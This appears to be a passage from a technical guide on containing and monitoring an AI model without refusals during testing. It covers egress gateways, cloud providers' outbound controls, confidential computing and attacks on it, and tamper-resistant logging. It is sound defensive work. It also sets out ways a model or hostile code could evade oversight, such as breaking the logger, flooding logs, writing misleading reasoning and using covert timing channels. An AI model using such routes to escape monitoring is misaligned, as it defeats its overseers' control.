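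Staging removes the mirror from the sandbox's network. It also simplifies the second layer, because the provider's rules can block all outbound traffic from the sandbox's host and don't need updating when package sites change addresses. But if the model needs a package that nobody staged, the task fails, which may make a test less realistic. Staging is still the better default for a model without refusals, and the operator can add missing packages between runs.

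The operator can load the weights in the same way. A thief could steal them over the same fast connection, so the operator should open it only for loading and close it before the first prompt.

### What providers document

Providers differ most in their control of outbound traffic. Among the large clouds, Google Cloud documents private nodes, network policies and a perimeter around a customer's cloud resources. Google says the perimeter keeps data inside even if an attacker has stolen credentials. The customer has to turn on most of these controls. Kubernetes lets pods communicate freely until someone adds a policy, as CoreWeave and AWS's *Configure Kubernetes Network Policies for hybrid nodes* both note.

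CoreWeave, a specialist GPU cloud, supports default-deny policies in its Kubernetes service, but each policy must leave open a range of 16,384 addresses that CoreWeave's platform uses. Otherwise, name lookups and administrative commands stop working. CoreWeave advises customers to allow the entire range because the ports in use can change. The range contains shared services whose other connections the operator cannot inspect.

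Customers have to open a support ticket to use rules that name a website instead of a numerical address, because these rules need a setting that only CoreWeave can change. Adding such a rule too early can stop all name lookups. Customers also need a ticket to turn on Hubble, the tool that shows which connections the rules allow or block. An operator could avoid some of these difficulties by giving the sandbox's microVM no network card, as in Tracekit Box, so that only the gateway needs the platform's services.

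Shadeform is a marketplace for GPU machines from other companies. According to Shadeform's *Setup Firewall Using UFW*, the platform provides no firewall rules, and customers should set up a firewall on the rented machine. Such a firewall runs in the kernel it is supposed to restrict, so it cannot serve as an independent second layer.

| | Google Cloud | CoreWeave | Shadeform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of provider | Large cloud | Specialist GPU cloud | GPU marketplace |
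| Documented outbound controls | Private nodes, network policies, perimeter around cloud resources | Network policies | None through the platform |
| Where they take effect | Provider's network and the customer's machines | Mainly the customer's machines | Only a firewall that the customer installs on the machine |
| Main difficulty | The customer must turn on and combine several controls | The provider's address range stays open, and some settings need a ticket | No independent second layer |

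CoreWeave also filters traffic on the network cards of its physical servers, but the operator can only ask for a rule there.

Several other GPU providers document firewalls for incoming traffic, including Lambda in *Firewalls*, Vultr in *Enable Firewall* (2024) and SF Compute in *Firewalls*. These firewalls help protect the inference node from outsiders but do not stop code on the node from contacting the internet, so an operator should ask about outbound rules before renting. Lambda customers can attach rules specific to a machine only when they launch it.

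Outbound control can be inexpensive. DigitalOcean's *How to Configure Firewall Rules* describes a free firewall in the provider's network that blocks all outbound traffic unless a rule permits it. Because the tool sandbox needs no GPU, an operator can rent it from a provider with good outbound rules and rent the inference node elsewhere. The request gateway then needs an encrypted connection to the node, which should accept connections only from the gateway. This arrangement contains the model's commands, but it does not stop someone who takes over the node from copying the weights out.

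### Failing open and failing closed

A control *fails open* if work continues without it when it breaks, and *fails closed* if work stops. GitLab's sandbox fails open by default. GitLab runs agents' jobs on machines called runners and uses Anthropic's Sandbox Runtime program to restrict the jobs' file and network access. If the program is missing or lacks the privileges it needs, the job runs without the sandbox and can reach anything the runner can reach.

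GitLab chose to let jobs continue where the sandbox cannot start. The job's log contains a warning, but the job can finish normally, so a user who looks only at the result may not notice that the sandbox was missing. This is reasonable for a developer who wants a trusted agent to fix a bug, but a test of a harmful model would continue without its main control.

GitLab's sandbox became generally available in version 18.8, and version 19.6 added a setting that makes a job fail if the sandbox program is missing. The setting checks for the program inside the job's own environment, so a project that supplies its own container image or set-up commands also controls which program the check finds. GitLab therefore says it cannot guarantee isolation for those projects. A check that ran outside the job's environment would be stronger. GitLab also recommends a firewall on the runner's host or a Kubernetes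 network policy as a second layer of protection in case a job runs without the sandbox.

Tracekit Box fails closed in most situations. It normally will not start without a signer, which a separate test confirmed. If the signer stops responding later, the gateway refuses all new connections and no new commands can start. If the system cannot store an important record, such as the use of a token, it stops the microVM and tries to record the loss.

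If someone orders the signer to quarantine a job, the host may take up to about 15 seconds to detect the order, because after the first minute it checks only at that interval. In 15 seconds, a link limited to 1 Mbit/s can carry almost 2 megabytes, far more than is needed to send a set of stolen keys. An operator who needs a faster stop should also be able to cut the connection in the provider's network.

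If all 64 sessions in the running example depend on one signer and the system fails closed, a fault in the signer halts them all. In a test of a harmful model, this usually wastes some time on rented GPUs, which is much easier to accept than an unrecorded connection to an outside system.

### An acceptance test

The operator should test the rules by attempting both permitted and forbidden connections, because reading the configuration is not enough to show that they work. GitLab suggests running a job that prints the results. For a hostile model's sandbox, the operator should also check the gateway's log and a test server it runs on the internet. If the sandbox reports a failure but the test server received the connection, the operator should conclude that the connection got through.

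| Starting point | Attempt | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Fetch an approved package | Succeeds, with an entry in the gateway's log (if packages are staged, the installation succeeds without a connection) |
| Sandbox | Contact the test server through the gateway | The gateway refuses and records the attempt |
| Sandbox | Contact the test server directly by its address | Fails, and nothing reaches the server |
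| Sandbox | Look up a name in a domain that the operator owns | Fails, and the domain's name server receives no query |
| Sandbox | Contact the metadata service | Fails |
| Sandbox | Contact its host's public address | Fails |
| Sandbox | Contact the inference node, the log store or another sandbox | Fails |
| Sandbox | Request an approved site but name a different one in the TLS message | The gateway refuses and records the attempt |
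| Sandbox | Send a placeholder to an approved site in the wrong header, on a connection the gateway reads | The gateway blocks and records the request |
| Sandbox's host | Contact the test server without using the gateway | The provider's network blocks it |
| Sandbox's host | Change a firewall rule with the host's own cloud account | The provider denies permission |
| Inference node | Contact the test server | Fails |
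| Inference node | Contact a machine outside its partition on the fast network | Fails |
| Sandbox, with the gateway or signer stopped | Fetch an approved package and start a new job | No connection opens and no job starts |

The first row guards against a misleading pass, since on a broken network every forbidden connection would fail even if the rules didn't work. The attempts from the sandbox's host test the second layer, the provider's rules, separately because attempts from inside the sandbox normally stop at the gateway.

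The operator should rerun the whole test after every change to an image, an allowlist, a driver or a provider's service. A setting can appear correct before it has taken effect. For example, CoreWeave's *audit mode*, which is useful for trying out new rules, records forbidden connections without blocking them. Changes to this setting take effect only after a restart, so an operator who turns audit mode off and forgets to restart will see the correct setting while forbidden connections still go through. The test would reveal this immediately. Ghosh's 13 checks took less than half a minute, so an operator can also run such a test before each batch of tasks.

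## Confidential computing and attestation under test

Network tests cannot detect someone at the provider copying the inference node's memory, because a copy made on the host never passes through the operator's gateway. *Confidential computing* addresses this risk with *confidential VMs*, virtual machines whose memory the processor encrypts with keys that the host's software never receives. Intel sells this feature as TDX and AMD as SEV-SNP, and Arm has a design called the Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA). NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs have a confidential mode that extends the protection to the GPU and its connections.

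### From a measured start to readable weights

Encrypted memory is worth little if the provider can substitute an ordinary virtual machine without the operator noticing. *Attestation* lets the operator check. The hardware signs a statement of which software the machine started with. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe this for an Intel processor with B200 GPUs, and NVIDIA describes how it controls the key to the weights. In the running example, the steps are:

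1. The operator builds the virtual machine's image, calculates its expected *measurement* (a digest of the software that loads at the start) and encrypts the weights.
2. The provider's host starts the virtual machine. The processor encrypts its memory and measures the software as it loads.
3. The operator's checking service sends a fresh random number, so that nobody can reuse an old report. The processor returns a signed report with the measurement and that number, and each GPU returns a signed report on its own state.
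4. The service checks that the signatures lead back to Intel and NVIDIA and that the measurement is on the operator's list.
5. If everything matches, a *key-release authority* sends the key that decrypts the weights. The virtual machine decrypts them and copies them to the GPUs over an encrypted link.

If the provider adds a program to the image that copies prompts, the measurement changes and the weights stay encrypted. The weights also stay encrypted if the operator installs a security update and forgets to add the new measurement to the list. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version, lists a public tool for calculating the expected measurement.

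Encryption slows the last step, copying the weights from main memory to the GPU. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.5 GB a second in one test and about 10 in another, compared with 51.6 without encryption. Even at the lowest rate, copying 1 TB of weights takes less than five minutes, and the operator does it only once per start.

Attestation measures software only when it starts and, as Abdollahi and colleagues point out, does not prove that the software remains uncompromised. If a specially written prompt takes over the inference software an hour later, the original attestation report will still look correct.

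### Dividing the trust

NVIDIA's trust model assigns responsibilities to several parties. In the running example, the provider is what NVIDIA calls the "platform operator". The operator fills three of NVIDIA's other roles, because it owns the edited model, decides what data may enter, and writes the application around the model. The table shows the remaining roles.

| Party | Trusted for | Has no access to |
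|---|---|---|
| Provider | Keeping the machine available and starting it correctly | Unencrypted weights, their keys, decrypted memory |
| Supplier of the confidential-computing software | A correct implementation, measurements that others can verify, security fixes | The keys to the weights, unless it also runs the release service |
| Key-release authority | Applying the release policy and keeping an audit record | Administration of the host or virtual machine, by default |
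| Client | Sending permitted inputs | The model's internals, administrative control |

The key-release authority needs the most care. If the provider's staff administer it, they may be able to defeat the protection by approving a false measurement and obtaining the key. The operator should run this service on its own premises or with a company independent of the provider. The makers of the processor and GPU remain in the trusted computing base, since every signature depends on them.

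NVIDIA says its confidential computing model does not protect against threats such as a malicious image, flaws in the inference software, an application that logs more than it should, side channels and physical attacks. A *side channel* is an unintended clue to secret data, such as which parts of memory a program uses. The provider can also switch the machine off at any time.

Outside researchers can check only part of the system. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) notes that the GPU's kernel module is the only open-source component. The researchers experimented on that module, had to infer how some other parts work, and reported their security findings to NVIDIA.

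### What the provider can no longer see

Confidential computing protects the operator from the provider by preventing the host's administrators from reading the weights, prompts and replies while the model runs. It also strengthens logs whose security depends on erasing old keys, because an administrator who copies the memory gets only encrypted data.

Log records on disk need separate protection. Abdollahi and colleagues note that Arm's design does not stop someone from reading stored data or replacing it with an older version, so the operator should encrypt the records before they leave the confidential VM.

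Confidential computing and attestation do not protect the outside world from the model, which can send destructive commands from a confidential VM just as it can from an ordinary one. Under NVIDIA's trust model, the customer's own policy governs outbound traffic and log retention. An operator who turns on confidential mode still needs the tool sandbox, the egress gateway and the log store.

Confidential mode may make harm harder to notice. The host's ordinary debugging and administrative tools cannot access the workload, so the provider cannot inspect it for abuse. Someone who stole an edited model could run it on rented confidential GPUs, where the provider could read neither the weights nor the prompts. The operator's own staff could also misuse the model, and without confidential mode the provider might have been the only outside party able to notice.

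On the other hand, if a provider can search its customers' memory for abuse, its staff can also copy a model that doesn't refuse harmful requests. The model's replies during testing may also contain working attack code, which fewer people should be able to read. Even without access to memory, the provider can see which addresses the machine contacts and how much data it sends, and it can cut the connection if someone complains.

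Confidentiality is therefore easier to justify for the inference node than for the tool sandbox, where it protects little and removes a potential observer.

Attestation could restore some of the lost oversight. Abdollahi and colleagues suggest that a booking website could verify that a request comes from an agent confined under a known policy. An operator could also prove to a provider or regulator that its virtual machine started with a particular logging program, though this would help only if someone had reviewed that program.

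### The cost on current GPUs

Two groups measured the performance overhead of confidential mode in 2026. Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, used a server with eight B200 GPUs and ran each test with the mode on and off. Wang, Waqas and Smith, who work for Anonym, a part of Mozilla, tested one H100 that they rented from Google Cloud in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026).

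The table gives the loss as a share of normal output. vLLM and SGLang are open-source programs for running language models. The first row gives the batch size, the number of replies the GPU processes at the same time. The other rows give the number of requests in progress, which is usually close to the batch size unless some requests are waiting.

| Source | GPUs | Model | Batch or requests | Software | Output lost |
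|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Qwen3.5-9B | 8 | vLLM | 33% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Qwen3-8B | 16 | SGLang | 34% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Qwen3-8B | 64 | SGLang | 39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Qwen2.5-72B | 1 to 32 | SGLang with fixes | Under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 | 32 | SGLang with fixes | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 | 64 | SGLang with fixes | 5% |
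| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 | Mistral-7B | 100 | Not named | 14% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 50 | Not named | 17% |

Wang and colleagues' headline figures look worse than these. At a fixed request rate, they report throughput gaps of 17.7% for Mistral-7B and 21.1% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, but they calculate the gaps as a share of throughput in confidential mode. As a share of normal throughput, the losses are 15.0% and 17.5%. The wait for the first token grew by 21.8% and 27.8%.

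Most of the variation in the B200 results comes from software. Each instruction from the processor to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode because it travels over an encrypted channel. In the vLLM test, each step of generating replies needed about 185 instructions. This added 2.28 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.51, so output fell by a third. Larger batches spread this delay over more replies. Software can also combine many instructions into one, which cut the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times in a synthetic test with 181 instructions per step.

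Standard SGLang lost output for a different reason. It normally copies each finished token off the GPU while the next step runs, but confidential mode makes the GPU wait for the copy. The fixes move this copying to a separate worker. The released versions did not yet include them, so Asad and Grunseid had to build them, and an operator who installs standard software should expect the larger losses.

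Encrypting the traffic between GPUs adds overhead that software cannot remove. This overhead has the largest effect when replies are short. On MiniMax-M2.7 with 32 requests, the performance loss was 14.4% for replies of 256 tokens and 1.1% for replies of 2,048. Training on eight GPUs took 11% to 13% longer in the better configurations.

The 5.4% loss measured for 64 requests would reduce the running example's output from 3,200 to about 3,030 tokens a second, which is a small reduction in return for protecting the weights. The result comes from a single run of a smaller model, with a margin of about two percentage points, and the company that reported it likely has an interest in the technology. The operator should repeat the test on its own model before relying on the figure.

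Availability may be a bigger obstacle than speed. Wang and colleagues report that Google Cloud's confidential H100 service requires a machine type with a single 80-gigabyte GPU, which cannot hold 1 TB of weights. Asad and Grunseid add that confidential mode stops network cards from copying data directly out of GPU memory. This closes one possible route around the operator's gateway, but it also makes it harder to run a model across several servers.

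Confidential mode also disables detailed timing and profiling on the GPU, because these measurements could leak protected data. The operator can still log prompts, replies and overall speed from inside the virtual machine, but has fewer tools for investigating odd behaviour on the GPU.

### Putting the monitor on a network card

A confidential VM still shares a processor and memory with the provider's software, so code inside it could use this shared hardware as a covert channel to the host. IOValve, the fixed-rate traffic system by Lee and colleagues, avoids that channel by running its monitor on the DPU.

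The customer supplies the monitor's software and uses attestation to check that the DPU is running it. The DPU then restarts the server and installs the customer's chosen system on it. From then on, the DPU blocks all traffic except encrypted connections to the customer's own machines and to other servers the customer has listed. The server cannot change these rules.

Lee and colleagues tested whether software on the server could still influence the timing of network traffic. Heavy use of the server's memory raised the delay of an ordinary network transfer from 6.06 to 8.75 microseconds, which an outside observer could read as a signal. When the data came from the DPU's own memory, the same load raised the delay only from 7.04 to 7.09 microseconds. The test used two directly connected servers and covered only congestion in the memory and in the connection to the DPU.

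The design suits an inference node with a few fixed connections, but it would not work for a tool sandbox that has to contact public websites.

### Airlock: agent and supervisor in separate confidential VMs

If an agent and the program that supervises it share a confidential VM, the host cannot interfere with either, but the agent can still attack its supervisor. Airlock, the prototype by Abdollahi and colleagues, therefore runs each in its own confidential VM.

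The agent's virtual machine has no network card or disk of its own. Every file request and network connection goes through memory that only it and the supervisor's virtual machine can access. The firmware enforces this and prevents the agent's virtual machine from sharing memory with the host. The supervisor's attestation report covers these restrictions, so an outside party can check them together with the software.

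Suppose the agent wants to open an encrypted web connection (HTTPS) to a package site:

1. The request travels through the shared memory to the supervisor.
2. The supervisor checks the destination against the operator's network policy.
3. A logging program adds a record of the connection to a hash chain and anchors it in Azure Confidential Ledger, a Microsoft service that accepts new entries but never changes old ones.
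4. Only when the ledger confirms the entry does the connection open. If the site needs a credential, the supervisor replaces the agent's placeholder with the real one.

The ledger entry contains a digest and up to 8 kilobytes of the records themselves, so some or all of the local log's content survives if an intruder later deletes it. The first record in the chain is the supervisor's attestation report, which ties the records to the software that wrote them. The program adds a record every ten seconds even when nothing happens, so an auditor can distinguish an idle agent from a logger that has stopped.

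Waiting for the ledger before every file access would be too slow, so Airlock lets the agent continue and groups the records it doesn't wait for into batches, normally every two seconds. If an intruder takes over the supervisor's virtual machine, some recent records may be lost.

| Event | When its record reaches the ledger | What an intruder could remove |
|---|---|---|
| New HTTPS connection | Before the connection opens | Nothing |
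| Unencrypted web request | Shortly afterwards | Records from the last few seconds |
| DNS lookup | Shortly afterwards | Records from the last few seconds |
| File access | Shortly afterwards | Records from the last few seconds |
| Incoming traffic | Never | Airlock keeps no record |

An operator could close the gap for DNS by making lookups wait as well, though this would be somewhat slower. The HTTPS records show that a connection opened and where it led, but not what the agent sent through it. Airlock keeps one summary of reads and writes per open file.

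An operator who rents from Azure should choose a different ledger, because Microsoft would otherwise be both its provider and its witness.

Abdollahi and colleagues measured the parts separately. A signal's round trip between the two virtual machines took a median of 9.9 microseconds, compared with 38.5 when the host relayed it. Bulk transfers between them were 51% to 70% slower than between two programs in the same virtual machine, although the slowest still reached 4.1 gigabits a second. Most file operations slowed by less than 15%, but throughput fell by 35% when a program waited for each small write to reach the disk before continuing.

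In another test, an agent ran each of 12 tasks six times per configuration. The average task took 85.7 seconds without Airlock, 91.4 with it, and 95.0 with the ledger as well. The agent spent most of this time waiting for the model, which hid much of the overhead. Local work took a third longer.

The ledger delayed each new HTTPS connection by 259 milliseconds, for a total of 3.8 seconds in an average task. Most of these connections were calls to the model. The sandbox in the running example does not itself call the model, so its total delay would be shorter.

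These results are a best estimate of performance on real hardware, because no commercial processor with Arm's CCA was available and the researchers measured speed on a small development board that emulates it in software. The agent used a commercial model over the internet, so the evaluation does not cover GPU inference. The researchers based their case for Airlock's security on its design and did not ask a capable model to try to break out.

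An operator cannot install Airlock on an ordinary rented server, because it needs changes to the provider's firmware. A version for current Intel or AMD processors would need the manufacturer's cooperation. But an operator can now adopt the part of the design that holds each new connection until an outside party has a record of it, because that needs no special hardware.

### When the provider holds the machine

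All these designs exclude physical attacks from their threat models, but researchers have shown that such attacks are practical. In September 2025, they disclosed WireTap, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to obtain a key that Intel processors use to sign attestations. The attack took less than 45 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum. WireTap and a similar attack, Battering RAM, worked on machines with an older type of memory.

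TEE.fail, disclosed that October, extended the threat to newer machines. SecurityWeek reports that it affects Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. NVIDIA's GPU attestation depends on these confidential VMs, so it fails too. The researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that an attacker with a stolen signing key could run AI workloads with no protection.

A forged attestation defeats the sequence that protects the weights. The key-release authority receives a valid signature and the expected measurement, so it sends the key to a machine whose memory the provider can read. The attacker may not need access to the operator's server, since a signing key from another machine of the same kind could make an unprotected machine look genuine.

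Intel and AMD do not plan to fix this for existing products. Intel (2025) responded that its protection still does not cover such attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces TEE.fail and Battering RAM to the way current processors encrypt memory, which only a hardware change can correct.

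Some attacks need no physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted a root secret used for attestation on an older generation of AMD server processors. The TDXRay project used software on the host to trace which parts of memory an Intel confidential VM was using. In its *TDXRay* notice, AMD classifies the techniques as known side channels outside the SEV-SNP threat model and leaves it to software developers to write code that resists them.

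Lee and colleagues defend the use of confidential computing despite these attacks. They argue that a large cloud company has strong legal and commercial reasons not to attack its customers, and that the greater risk comes from individual employees and outside hackers. Most of these people have only remote access. The few who work in the data centre face guards and cameras, and can reach only one site. *TEE Anchor* likewise notes that guarded data centres resist physical attacks better.

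| Possible attacker | Access | What confidential mode offers |
|---|---|---|
| Remote administrator, or a hacker in the provider's systems | Software only | Good protection, apart from side channels and flaws in particular processors |
| Technician in a guarded data centre | Physical, at one site | Some protection, which depends on the guards and on how little time the technician has |
| The provider as a company | Physical, for as long as it likes | Little protection against a determined attack |
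| Individual who rents out a machine through a marketplace | Physical, often without supervision | Little protection against a determined attack |

With confidential computing, an operator therefore has to trust fewer people at the provider, but still has to trust the provider. The protection is weakest on machines from unknown suppliers, where an operator might want it most. Passing attestation is not enough reason to put a model without refusals on such a machine.

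WireTap recommends that networks that rely on attestation stop admitting arbitrary machines. An operator can apply the same advice to the key-release authority. The authority should release the key only to specific machines that a known provider has identified in advance, and should reject processor generations whose attestation secrets researchers have extracted.

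## Log collection and retention in standards, contracts and law

Attestation can show that a machine started with the right logging program. Whether the operator can reconstruct an incident three months later depends on what records that program kept, where it sent them and who could delete them.

### Seven streams of records

No single log is enough, because for each one there is somebody who could falsify it. The table uses the layout described earlier.

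| Stream | Where the operator captures it | Who could falsify it | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | Request gateway | Whoever controls the gateway | What did the client ask, and what did the model reply? |
| Visible reasoning | Request gateway | Whoever controls the gateway; the model can also write misleading reasoning | What did the model write about its plans? |
| Tool calls and results | Harness | Whoever controls the harness; code in the sandbox can fake results | Which commands did the model give? |
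| Process events | Kernel of the sandbox's microVM | Code that takes over that kernel | What did a command actually start? |
| Network flows and DNS | Egress gateway, provider's network | Whoever controls the gateway's host; the provider, for its own records | What did the sandbox contact, and how much data left? |
| Account and configuration changes | Provider's audit service | The provider | Who changed a rule, opened the weights or used a key? |
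| GPU and host telemetry | Inference node, provider's management system | Whoever controls the node; the provider, for its own readings | Was the node doing work that no request explains? |

Suppose the model installs a software package, and the package quietly starts a second program that contacts an outside server. The tool-call log contains only the installation. The process events show the second program, and the gateway's records show where it connected and how much data it sent. An investigator needs all three to tell whether the model or the package's author planned the connection, and the model's visible reasoning may also help.

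GPU telemetry is useful mainly for comparison with the gateway's request log. If the GPUs were busy for an hour in which the gateway recorded no requests, somebody was probably bypassing the gateway to use the model. The account log covers thefts that don't involve the inference node, such as copying the weights from the storage service. Google Cloud advises customers to log all access to stored model files and to enable audit logs for the use of encryption keys.

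Log format also affects how quickly an investigator can find relevant entries. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted a failure in a synthetic log and looked for the one entry in which a safety rule had evaluated the harmful action. A text search returned 79 matches, 78 of them irrelevant, while a search on a named field returned only the right entry. They wrote both the log and the queries, so the difference may be smaller in practice, but separate fields for the tool, the rule and the verdict add little overhead.

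Ordinary security logging leaves out model-specific data. *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026), a memorandum from the director of the White House budget office, lists the minimum that US federal agencies' logs must support. The memorandum covers account identities, network addresses, and changes to data, privileges and equipment, but does not mention prompts or model outputs. An operator who met only this minimum could identify the account that ran a command but might have no record of why the model wrote it.

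### From the boundary to the log store

The operator should capture each stream at the sandbox's boundary where possible, but process events have to come from the microVM's own kernel. A microVM's disk and network requests are visible from the host, but the programs running inside it are not. The microVM should send process events out immediately, before hostile code can take over its kernel.

The log collector needs a credential that lets it add records but not read, change or delete them. A thief who steals this credential can add false entries but can't remove the true ones. Cloud storage supports this. For example, Microsoft's *Container-level write once, read many (WORM) policies for immutable blob data* describes "append blobs", files to which a program can only add blocks at the end.

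Each entry should carry the next number in its stream, assigned at the boundary. If entry 5,001 follows entry 4,999, an entry is missing. Numbering cannot reveal that the latest entries are missing, so the operator also needs each source to send a heartbeat, which is a short message sent at fixed intervals that contains the number of the source's latest entry. Airlock's logger writes similar regular records. The alarm for a missed heartbeat has to run in the log store's account, because a machine that has failed cannot report its own failure.

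Logs belong in a separate account, partly so that they survive if the monitored account is closed. Amazon's CloudTrail keeps running after a customer closes the account it monitors, but if it delivers logs to storage in that same account, AWS deletes the storage and delivery stops. The log account must also be out of reach of the administrators whose activity it records. When a company manages several accounts as a group, whoever controls the central management account can close any of the others, including the log account.

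### When logging fails

The operator has to decide in advance what should happen to the model when log records stop arriving. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers this decision in its catalogue of security measures, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020). One optional measure is to shut the system down, fully or partly, or run it in a reduced mode, unless another means of logging exists.

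In the running example, if the link to the log store fails for ten minutes while the model keeps running, the operator could lose 7.7 megabytes of output and 3 million process events. Stopping the model would mean paying for an idle eight-GPU server for those ten minutes. For a public service, it would also interrupt customers' access, which is the best argument for continuing.

A test of a harmful model has no such customers. If work continued without logs, the code under test could also break the logger to act unobserved. Logging should therefore fail closed, like the egress gateway.

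The rule for late records can differ by stream, since stopping everything whenever one record is late would be excessive. Under the method described earlier, commands already wait for the log store's confirmation, so an outage stops them automatically. Process events can wait in a buffer on the sandbox's host. At 1.5 megabytes a second, a 10-gigabyte buffer lasts almost two hours, but an intruder on the host could alter the buffered records. It is safer to limit buffering to about five minutes, after which the operator pauses the sandboxes and closes the egress gateway.

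Hostile code can also flood the log by starting thousands of processes. The operator should give each sandbox its own quota and stop only the sandbox that exceeds it, because with a shared quota one session could halt the other 63.

### Network taps

A network tap copies the traffic on a cable to a second device. The simplest tap for optical fibre is a passive splitter, made of two glass fibres fused together so that part of the light goes down each. The splitter runs no software, so an intruder who controls the server cannot switch it off. Taps are common in other industries. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* gives the example of Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, which used 60 devices to copy, timestamp and store traffic in Frankfurt.

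Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI. His working paper proposes a way for rival states to check each other's AI data centres, which is a harder problem than a single operator faces. In his design, the taps send out only hashes of the traffic, and the data centre's owner keeps the readable copy. The verifier later picks hashes at random, and the owner must enter the matching traffic into a secure checking environment on site. If the traffic is missing or does not match its hash, the owner fails the check.

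An operator could use the same division to show a regulator or client that its records are complete without disclosing dangerous text. A tap copies everything that crosses the cable, including traffic that no application logged, which covers part of the gap that hash chains and Merkle trees leave. The tap in Cankaya's design sends no timestamps, because their last digits could carry hidden data, so the recipients record the arrival time instead. An operator's log store can also record arrival times, and comparing them with the senders' timestamps will reveal delays.

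A tenant cannot install a tap, because doing so requires physical access to the provider's cables. Cankaya treats guards, inspections and access control as prerequisites, and he presents the whole system as a proposal for others to criticise. A tap also copies encrypted traffic without decrypting it, so the record shows that data left but not what the data was. The nearest substitutes on rented hardware are the egress gateway's records and any traffic records the provider offers. Both depend on software, but different parties control the machines that produce them, so a discrepancy between them is worth investigating.

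### Write-once storage and the ways around it

The log store has to survive an intruder who obtains an administrator's password. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* explains how customers of Amazon's S3 storage service can lock an object, such as a log file.

| Lock | How long it lasts | Who can end it early |
|---|---|---|
| Governance mode | Until a set date | Any user with a special permission |
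| Compliance mode | Until a set date | No user, not even the account's root user |
| Legal hold | Until someone removes it | Any user with permission to manage legal holds |

Governance mode prevents some accidents but little else. Amazon's web console includes the override in its requests by default, so an administrator who has the special permission can delete a locked log there as easily as an unlocked one. The logs of a harmful model therefore belong in compliance mode. Users can lengthen a retention period in compliance mode but can't shorten it, so an operator who typed ten years instead of one would have to pay for ten years of storage. AWS suggests testing the settings in governance mode first for this reason.

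An ordinary delete request to the storage service appears to succeed, but it only places a marker over the locked object and leaves the data there. Writing a new object under the same name also leaves the locked version in place. Investigators should therefore list every version before they conclude that a log is gone or trust the newest copy. A sender with permission to set retention periods can give its own records a shorter period than the store's default when it writes them. The operator should withhold that permission from the log collector and set a minimum period in the store's policy.

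Investigations often outlast a fixed retention period. A legal hold keeps an object locked after that period ends. S3 also offers an *event hold*, in which the retention period starts only when someone releases the hold. An operator could use it to keep all records until 180 days after a test programme ends.

Logs locked in compliance mode still depend on an account, a contract and usually an encryption key, and someone could lose or destroy the logs through any of these.

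| Event | Effect on locked logs | Time to react |
|---|---|---|
| Someone closes the account | Access ends, and AWS deletes the contents after 90 days | 90 days to reopen the account, with all debts paid in the first 30 |
| The operator does not pay | AWS may suspend access as soon as it gives notice, and may end the contract if the debt remains after 30 days | 30 days from the suspension |
| Someone schedules the deletion of the encryption key | The logs stay locked but become permanently unreadable | 7 to 30 days |

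Closing the AWS account is the only way to delete an object in compliance mode before its retention period ends. AWS sends a confirmation of the closure to the root user's email address, so the operator should make sure that more than one person reads mail sent there.

Under its customer contract, AWS may suspend an account that poses a security risk to a third party. If a model under test attacked an outside company from an AWS account, AWS would have grounds to suspend that account, and the operator could lose access to its logs just when investigators needed them. AWS promises to leave a customer's content in place for 30 days after most terminations, but not when it terminates for cause. The contract also makes customers responsible for backups and excludes liability for the value of lost content. The operator should therefore keep the logs, or at least a full copy, with a company other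 than the sandbox host.

Deleting the key is the fastest of the three, because the person who schedules the deletion can set a waiting period as short as seven days. The key cannot be used during that period, but an administrator can still cancel the deletion. AWS records the request in CloudTrail and lets customers set an alarm for attempts to use a key that is awaiting deletion. That alarm may never go off if nobody reads the logs, so the operator should also set one for the deletion request itself. Nobody whose actions the logs record should be able to delete the key.

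Azure, Microsoft's cloud, blocks one of these routes by preventing anyone from deleting a storage account while any container in it has a locked retention policy. An unlocked policy doesn't prevent this. According to Microsoft's *Configure immutability policies for containers*, nobody can delete a locked policy or shorten its retention period, and customers can extend the period at most five times. A locked policy may not protect the data if the whole subscription is deleted. When a customer asked about this on a Microsoft support page, the reply was only that the data is deleted "subject to retention policy". An operator who relies on Azure should get a clearer answer in writing.

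### How much there is to store

Suppose the 64 sandboxes in the running example together produce 5,000 process events a second. Event size depends heavily on the logger, so the table includes Zhao and colleagues' figures for Nitro (24 bytes) and the standard Linux logger (850 bytes).

| Records | One day | 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| Model output | 1.1 GB | 199 GB |
| Process events at 24 bytes | 10 GB | 1.9 TB |
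| Process events at 300 bytes | 130 GB | 23.3 TB |
| Process events at 850 bytes | 367 GB | 66 TB |

At 300 bytes an event, the process events take up 117 times as much space as the model's output. For structured records, 300 bytes is a reasonable planning figure, since Bindschaedler and colleagues measured 272 bytes for a plain record of an agent's action and 512 bytes for one with all their fields and integrity data.

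A single retention period for all log streams would be wasteful. Five years of model output would fill only 2 terabytes, so the operator can keep it long after deleting routine process events.

Logged prompts can take up much more space than outputs if the operator records every prompt in full, because the harness resends the whole conversation to the model at every turn. In a session of 100 turns that each add 1,000 tokens, the node receives about 5 million tokens, but only 100,000 of them are new. At four bytes a token, the full prompts take up about 20 megabytes and the new text 0.4 megabytes. The operator can store only the new text and a digest of each full prompt, which still allows an investigator to verify exactly what the model received.

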